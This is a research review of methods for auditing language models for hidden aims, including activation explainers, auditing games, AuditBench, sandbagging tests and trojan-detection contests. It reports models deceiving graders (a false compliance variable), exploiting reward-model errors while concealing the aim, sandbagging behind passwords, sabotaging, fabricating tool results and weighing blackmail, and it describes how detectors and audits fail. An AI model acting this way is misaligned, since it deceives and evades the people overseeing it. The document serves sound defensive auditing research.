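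The loss does not require an explanation to be readable. In some early runs, the score rose while the text became gibberish that only the reconstructor could use, so the researchers introduced the warm start. A separate penalty during reinforcement learning discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its initial style. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

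### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, which involved self-harm, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on the activations at successive tokens of the prompt. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and they included references to Russian at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

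They then searched the explanations of five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, for the names of languages. In each case, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The verbaliser was therefore not just naming languages at random.

The model seemed to infer a user's "real" language even when the prompt gave no good reason to. This suggested a fault in the fine-tuning data. Perhaps someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would train the model to guess that language from small clues. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

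This is strong evidence that the explanations were useful, because the faulty examples exist even if some details of the explanations were wrong. An activation oracle could have helped confirm the idea, but an investigator would first have needed a reason to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Autoencoders may also help detect evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not do so and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

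To measure this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript and explain the activation at each one. Another model flags the transcript if any of the 50 explanations refers to a test. It agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which shows that it classifies the explanations well, though the explanations themselves could still be false.

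Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect whether it believes it is being tested and checked whether the readings changed too. They first compared tests with real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the readings indicated this belief at a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

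The researchers also changed the model's activations by adding or subtracting a vector that represents being tested. Adding it raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

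*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that these checks do not establish a belief. The readings would change in the same way if an activation represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Some flagged explanations did little more than name SWE-bench, and a model might recognise the format of a benchmark question without concluding that anyone is testing it. The model organism mentioned earlier, which leaves a marker when it infers that it is being tested, could allow a more direct check.

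The percentages also don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested, so they are better suited to comparing two versions of a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged if just one explanation in 1,000 wrongly indicated awareness. Random selection can also miss the relevant passage. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long.

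### Invented details

Explanations often contain false statements about the text. In one experiment with a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, the verbaliser invented a line about someone wearing a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were about equally common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in explanations of nearby tokens. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

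Claims about a model's reasons are harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The explanations of the model's internal state described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The transcript shows the false statement, but the evidence for the motive comes from the explanations.

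### Does the verbaliser just repeat the text?

Another objection is that a verbaliser, or an oracle, might recover the text behind an activation and guess the rest of its output from that text. If so, an investigator could give the text to an ordinary language model instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations sometimes quote the text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on the tastes of 100 fictional people. The target model's prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to answer questions about that person, such as their favourite food. On open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without the training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The answers were not in the prompt, so the oracle must have got some information about them from the activations, though not very reliably.

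*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave identical prompts to models with different secret words, "moon", "ship" and "snow", and used the same verbaliser for every model. At positions where the text was the same, the explanations named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbaliser that only recovered the text could not produce this difference.

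### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even an explanation that draws on more than the text may be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld argue that training rewards an explanation for identifying an activation, not for describing its role correctly. Suppose that an activation is associated with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the verbaliser adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the associated words to recover the activation. Giving a false motive would change the reward only if the wording changed the reconstructed activation, so the motive's truth would affect the reward only indirectly.

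Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to form hypotheses and then testing these by other means, since they do not treat reconstruction as proof. One way is to edit an explanation, run both versions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 normally rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned this rhyme. When the researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse and added the resulting difference, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

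In a similar experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the answer, but say that it might represent the instructions rather than a belief about the reward. They also point out that auditors are most likely to lack independent evidence when looking for a hidden aim in a real model. They suggest editing each claim about an activation's role and marking it as unsupported unless the edit changes the model's behaviour as the claim predicts.

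Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test gave competing explanations *c* of the same activation *h* to the reconstructor *R* and ranked them by

score(c) = cosine(R(c), h).

The verbaliser's own explanation scored higher than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed one claim in an explanation to something that was not in the conversation. The original scored higher than the altered version in 60.2% of cases. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is compatible with the 50% expected by chance.

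The experiment assumes that the original explanation is true. Because verbalisers often invent details, it may sometimes have compared two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. It also covers only claims about the conversation, not about what the model plans or intends. The finding supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, but one small experiment on one autoencoder does not show how large the problem is.

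### Longer training can make audits worse

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for an autoencoder trained on Qwen3-8B. One test measures latent knowledge, information that a model has but does not report reliably. They asked Qwen for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's explanations of its activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so testing a stronger model would require different questions.

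Another test is whether explanations of activations reveal the influence of a hint. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside the correct answer, then one with the symbol beside a wrong answer. If Qwen gives that answer, the researchers remove the symbol and ask again to find out whether it caused the mistake. A judge then has to determine whether the symbol caused the mistake from an explanation of the activation at the symbol. This is harder than describing the text, because it depends on what Qwen would have answered without the hint.

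In the fabrication test, researchers give Qwen a clerical task with a broken tool and keep the cases in which it invents a result without admitting it. Explanations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represents the result as invented. Such signs appeared only about 1% of the time for transcripts without a fabrication. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

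Scores on all the tests tracked over time rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, scores for identifying a book's period and describing how the model solved a mathematics problem fell, and scores for detecting a hint's influence stopped improving, even though reconstruction continued to improve. A developer who tracked only the variance explained would not notice these changes. Because explanations are limited in length, the verbaliser may replace information that helps an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

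Bazzani and Mossing improved most scores by giving the verbaliser both activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions. They also added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made explanations more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague.

The computation needed for explanations also limits how much of a transcript an auditor can examine. The Claude verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the result reduces this work. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped detect fabrications, whose signs extended over the whole invented passage, but made secret words harder to find because their signs were concentrated in one place.

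Torrielli and colleagues instead chose positions based on the chat's structure. Explaining 5% of the positions preserved at least 95.8% of the success rate on three of four datasets, although on one of those three a random 5% worked just as well. Their selection method also learned from labelled examples of the threat, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not have.

### A comparison on fine-tuned models

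Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same text. The verbaliser recovered the secret word for most of the secret-word models, although it had not been trained on such differences. The word appeared most often at positions before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. An investigator could therefore find it without a special prompt and before the model had written anything. But "book" and "song" appeared in explanations of many models with other secrets, so an investigator needs to compare several models before trusting a word.

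Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared all of the methods, including those left out of the secret-word tests, on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An agent used each method's output to describe what the fine-tuning had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The black-box agent had none of this output but could send the models up to five prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Black-box agent |
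|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The activation difference lens had the best average and needs no training, but the oracle did better on financial advice, and the ranking is uncertain with only three models. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, both methods averaged 2 out of 5. Half of their fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, which largely removed the misalignment outside the subject of the harmful advice.

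The autoencoder's explanations usually began by describing a text's style, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent often took the style to be the main finding. More training may help. Rewarding the verbaliser for naming known secret words raised its success rate from 9.2% to 35.8% on new Qwen models, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% on Gemma.

None of these fine-tuned models needed a trigger. Like other methods that read activations, a verbaliser may miss a trojan whose trigger is absent from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put its own trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. They have not found this to be a problem in their audits, but do not know how serious the limitation is.

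## Can investigators uncover a hidden aim without knowing what to look for?

Investigators use most of the methods described so far to answer a specific question, such as whether an input sets off a trojan or how a fine-tuned model differs from its parent. Someone examining a new model before release doesn't know which question to ask. Researchers study this harder task with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a second group, which knows nothing about the training, tries to work out what is wrong. Because the first group knows the answer, it can grade the second group's findings.

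### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game based on a weakness in chatbot training. Part of the training teaches a chatbot to write answers that get high scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that had learned about these mistakes could exploit them instead of giving good answers.

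The red team, which prepared the game, invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. One was that they give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, learned about the mistakes from synthetic documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these discussed a fictitious study by researchers at the University of Oxford. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. Because the behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned they score well, this generalisation is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. At first it readily admitted this aim, so the red team also trained it to conceal its reasons.

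Four teams then investigated the model, three with a representative sample of the training data and one with no training data. After a period of open investigation, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them for its underlying cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to name systematic errors in reward models as the cause and identify all 52 behaviours.

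Three teams uncovered the hidden aim. Investigators chatted with the model and noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They also began the model's answer for it with a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models. The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. The teams could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

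A researcher on the best-performing team found training documents about reward-model errors in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One of these features responded most strongly to the documents about reward-model errors. A search engine that ranked training documents by their similarity in meaning to the same sentence found them equally well, so finding them did not require access to the model's activations.

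The features were more useful when the clue was less direct. A search for documents similar to the omelette recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some related to reward-model errors. The researchers turned those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

Only one team had no access to the training data, and it failed. The game therefore cannot separate the effect of the team's access from that of its skill, though lack of data is the obvious explanation. In the online discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a reader doubted that this team was as good as professional jailbreakers, people who specialise in getting models to break their rules. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real fault may not have a small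 set of documents that explains it.

The documents may also have made the secret easier to extract. When given an empty prompt, the model revealed information about the reward-model mistakes in 2.4% of its outputs. One of the researchers wrote in the same discussion that this rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of the original pre-training data.

### Agents in the same game

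People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that played the game with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools, and won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four of them would include at least one correct answer about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), so the harder part may be recognising that answer among the wrong ones. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, which may make the figures unrepresentative.

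Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders could replace the training data. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know about the original game. They trained the autoencoder on general text that excluded the documents about the Oxford study. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without the autoencoder won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

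In a typical successful case, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations of the model's activations that described this behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and they did not reliably help.

Grading was easier than in the original game because an agent could win by showing that the model knew its behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models, without listing all 52. These rates are therefore not comparable with the three human wins out of four. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

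The verbaliser starts as a copy of the suspect model, so it had already learned about the fictitious study, and its explanations may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the suspect learned, but it weakens the claim that the agent read the aim from the activations. The results also depended on the layer. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often named individual biases but did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

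Agents that could search only the pre-training text did better than agents that could search all the training data, because those with all the data expected the fault to come from later stages of training and mostly looked there. Agents with only the pre-training text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. For these agents, the autoencoder distracted more than it helped.

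### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one hidden behaviour cannot show which of them work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers. Others appear only in certain contexts; for example, some of the models subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy.

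Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on conversations then confessed on about 9% of test prompts, while those trained on documents confessed on about 51%.

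To make the hidden aims harder to uncover, the researchers used automated attacks to get the models to confess, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, they used a stronger form of this training that also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The stronger training reduced confession rates to about 1% for models trained on conversations and 2% for those trained on documents.

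In all 13 configurations, the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model and set that model's instructions. In 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times in each configuration, a total of 11,648 runs. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

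| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues gave a slightly higher figure of about 37% for chat alone when they announced the benchmark. Both figures depend heavily on allowing the agent ten guesses. An agent whose ten guesses were independent and each had only a 4.3% chance of being right would succeed in about 36% of runs. Wrong guesses are not penalised. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would report one in a clean model. Llama also has faults of its own, which an agent might correctly report without getting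 any credit.

The most successful tools take the model under investigation out of its usual role. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer, user sampling makes it write the user's message, and text completion gives it plain text with no chat format. None of these tools helped when the investigating agent had to think of the inputs itself. In the scaffolded versions, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs, and the tool ran them all and returned the results.

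Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Given the overall rate of 58.0%, this implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The difference is plausible because a model that has learned from documents describing its behaviour may write similar text when it is not in a chat.

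White-box tools helped on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. The five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate there, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest group combined the stronger training with behaviour learned from conversations. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone there, and the best did 2.1 points better, a difference that could easily be chance with 224 runs per tool.

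### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, using a language model to judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because agents made little use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out in document-trained models. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the suspect model's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

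Noisy tools can also distract an agent from a search that would have worked. Steering towards honesty, which adds a vector to the suspect's activations, often produced false confessions of misalignment. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The transcripts helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60.

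The remaining difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents still misread it as flattery.

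A behaviour called contextual optimism shows how a tool can close this gap. The model gives only positive feedback to users who are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so the user's employer works like a trojan's trigger. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped, perhaps because the general prompts used with most of them did not activate the behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigating agent then compared the model's answers to users from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had received the weaker training against confession.

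Evidence can also get lost when an agent summarises its own work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release model audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and also included two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher had two hours to review the results.

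The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left these findings out of the overall report, and they barely changed the averages. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.08. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts was enough to find the other two saboteurs.

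### A game about deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, UK AISI and its partners ran a game with a stronger test for false positives. The red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task and Oak only on computer security exercises. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits intended to confuse the blue team. The blue team did not know how many models were underperforming, but it had a small, trusted model for comparison.

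In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's confidence that each model was underperforming.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
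| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the trusted model with inert layers added | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for each underperforming model and at most 50% for each benign one.

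Black-box tests misled investigators the most. They found nothing suspicious in the answers from Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model, but they found plenty to suspect in the benign models. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on difficult science questions as a possible deliberate attempt to look average. Investigators also suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, although it was functionally identical to the trusted model.

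The team also tried many instructions to see whether any raised a model's score. Benign models often improved as much as the underperforming ones, sometimes after irrelevant instructions. The team had made no false accusations in an easier practice game, where the benign models had no odd habits.

The blue team did better with probes, which it trained on activations recorded while each model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, and later analysis showed that they fell when the prompt contained the password. But double negatives also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and Maple scored high because the ordinary conversations used for comparison were poorly chosen. Oak's probes did not help detect its underperformance. The team could not tell which results to trust, so it largely ignored the probe that was right about Cedar.

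Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The team trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, as in the earlier work on password-locked models, and looked for a large rise in its score. Cedar improved strongly on many tasks, which exposed it. The team did not have time to try this on the security exercises. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, although Oak had been hiding only 13 points.

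Benign models can also improve with training. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. In noughts and crosses, most models improved greatly because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Fine-tuning on the task itself therefore removed underperformance reliably, but was less reliable as proof that the underperformance had existed. The game involved only five models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate detection or false positive rates.

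### White-box tools or better prompts?

AuditBench's results favour better prompts over white-box tools, even in some cases where a white-box tool helped. In one such case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, and the model had been trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The investigating agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features pointed it to AI policy and raised this to 8, while activation oracles raised it to 14. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15 without access to the model's weights.

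*Pando* (2026) warns that a white-box tool may seem useful only because it leads investigators to ask better questions, which they could also have found by prompting. The paper compares white-box and black-box methods on the same questions and answers, using models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were misleading or absent, some methods did better than prompting by using gradients to estimate which parts of the input affected a decision, but most white-box methods still failed.

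This may help explain why the auditing games disagree. Many AuditBench models reveal something about their behaviour when they write outside the assistant's role, so investigators can find it by varying their prompts. Prompting revealed nothing about Cedar, but a probe and fine-tuning both gave some information. In the hidden-objective game, agents without access to the training data seldom won until they had explanations of the model's activations.

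AuditBench also did not test natural language autoencoders or fine-tuning, and its agent was a small model that used its tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect a better agent to need less scaffolding. A more capable agent might also make better use of the white-box evidence, although the results on the hardest models show little sign of that yet. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's measured benefit can depend on how researchers implanted the behaviour, which a later section discusses.

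Varied prompts are the sensible place for an auditor with limited time to start, because they take little effort and need no special access. If the prompts reveal nothing, the auditor has more reason to try probes, explanations of activations and fine-tuning, provided that they have the white-box access these methods normally require.

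## How well do detectors do on models they were not built for?

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who tested a detector on models they had trained or chosen themselves. This makes it easy to tune the detector, even unintentionally, to one way of planting trojans. Someone scanning a downloaded model needs to know how well the detector works on trojans its developers have never seen. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that built 19,264 models, is the largest attempt to measure this.

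### Tests on hidden models

Reese and colleagues explain that in each detection round, the organisers divided the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on its own computers without internet access. The program had to estimate the probability that each model contained a trojan, without help from the team. A team could still submit a new version about every 12 hours and keep any changes that raised its test score, so the organisers used the holdout set to check for this trial and error.

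The rounds began in 2020 with image classifiers, then covered text models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and ended with language models of up to 9 billion parameters. The teams also got fewer example models to learn from as the programme went on, with 1,000 in the first round and only 12 in the first round on large language models. Large models are expensive to produce, and the three rounds on them contained 194 models, about 1% of the programme's total.

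The table gives the best AUROC in each of 17 rounds for three teams that used trigger inversion and related methods.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUROC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text models (sentiment, names, question answering) | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors for Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
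| Malware detectors for network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These scores are high for such varied models, but each is the best of several attempts. In the February 2021 image round, the three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same models. A defender with a new kind of model would have to choose a detector before knowing which one works.

A perfect AUROC also does not determine where to set the alarm threshold. In the language model round, two teams' detectors ranked every trojaned model above every clean one, but their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A value of 0.30 corresponds to a typical *p* of about 0.74 (e^−0.30 ≈ 0.74), so the detectors were much less certain than their perfect ranking suggests. A defender would need some labelled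 models of the same kind to set the threshold.

### From one round to the next

The second, third and fourth rounds of the TrojAI programme all used image classifiers, and its testers ran the detectors from each round on the models from all three. One team's detectors did well on third-round models but poorly on models from the other two rounds. Several of another team's third-round detectors also worked on second-round models, but none did well on fourth-round models. That team's fourth-round detectors were more general, and some also did well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round models.

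All three rounds used image classifiers, so these were small changes compared with a move from images to text. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. In object detection, for example, a picture can contain many objects, each with its own box and label, so a scanner must search many more combinations of source, target and position. Several existing scanners for image classifiers took an average of 50 hours per object detector, while the round allowed ten minutes.

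The testers also looked for overfitting within the fourth round. After a poor first attempt, one team submitted three detectors that did very well on the public training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests it was no longer memorising examples. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions.

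In a wider analysis, many detectors worked well despite changes in a model's architecture or source data. They were extremely sensitive to other differences, including the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the trigger's characteristics. A defender usually knows a downloaded model's architecture but not how someone trained it, which makes it hardest to check for the differences that affect detectors most.

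Ensembles of detectors from different teams did better than those from a single team, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. These ensembles improved results on the test models, but the benefit on the holdout models varied.

A few methods did transfer well. One detector for game-playing agents had an AUROC of 0.99 in a simple world with deadly lava, and 0.98 in a randomised version of that world without retuning. It looks for a strong aversion to the lava in an agent's decisions, which clean agents showed and trojaned agents lacked. BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs a chatbot's target output, got a perfect score on a revised set of language models at its first attempt. Both methods look for a side effect of the trojan that does not depend on the form of the trigger, which may be why they needed no adjustment.

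### Weak trojans and large language models

TrojAI's organisers normally included a trojaned model only if its trigger worked reliably. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trojan that works one time in five if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly. Later training can also weaken a trojan, and in Zhan and colleagues' experiments it left attack success rates of 7% to 20%.

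To see whether detectors would notice weaker trojans, the testers ran every detector submitted for the question-answering round on models they had previously rejected. A model had originally needed a score above 0.75 for how closely its triggered answers matched the target, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. The detectors had apparently learned signs of a trojan that do not depend on how often it succeeds.

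The results were different for large language models. Every trigger in the original models had to have an attack success rate above 95%, and four teams' detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on those models. On 12 models with weaker trojans, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The exact scores are uncertain with so few models, but a perfect result on strong trojans does not guarantee good results on weak ones.

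The trojans in the original language model round were also unusually easy to find, because the triggers and targets were fixed strings that the models had memorised. Given the word "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. For a later round, the organisers designed a less predictable target behaviour, in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a related fictional product. Reese and colleagues list no trigger inversion score for that round.

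Overall, they conclude that large language models represent a "security crisis". They argue that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. TrojAI's text triggers were words and short phrases, so this conclusion goes beyond what the programme tested. The programme also left out reasoning models and agents, and did very little work on models with more than seven billion parameters. Still, a perfect score on 12 models with memorised strings is no reason to reject the conclusion.

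### The detection competitions

Academic competitions ran alongside TrojAI. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 contest, which used small image classifiers. In the main track, entrants received 1,000 labelled networks and had to classify 1,000 unlabelled ones of the same kinds as trojaned or clean. The winners had an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.74 for Neural Cleanse, the best of the standard methods the organisers ran.

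In other tracks, entrants had to work out what the trojan did. The best entry identified the target class correctly for 98.6% of the networks. Finding the trigger was much harder, even though entrants only had to predict the position and shape of a rectangular patch and could ignore its colours. The organisers scored predictions by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. The winning average was 28.4%, against 6.6% for the best standard method, so the winning predictions often overlapped the real trigger but did not match it. Two equal squares overlap this much when one is shifted sideways by slightly more than half its width.

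In a further track, entrants built trojans meant to escape detection, and the organisers' detectors did no better than chance against the best of them. The organisers then used one of the leading entries to make 1,000 new networks and asked the other contestants to find the trojans. Two teams ranked the networks perfectly, while the best standard method had an AUROC of 0.60. Trojans that defeat existing detectors may therefore still be detectable, at least by researchers who know what kind of attack to expect.

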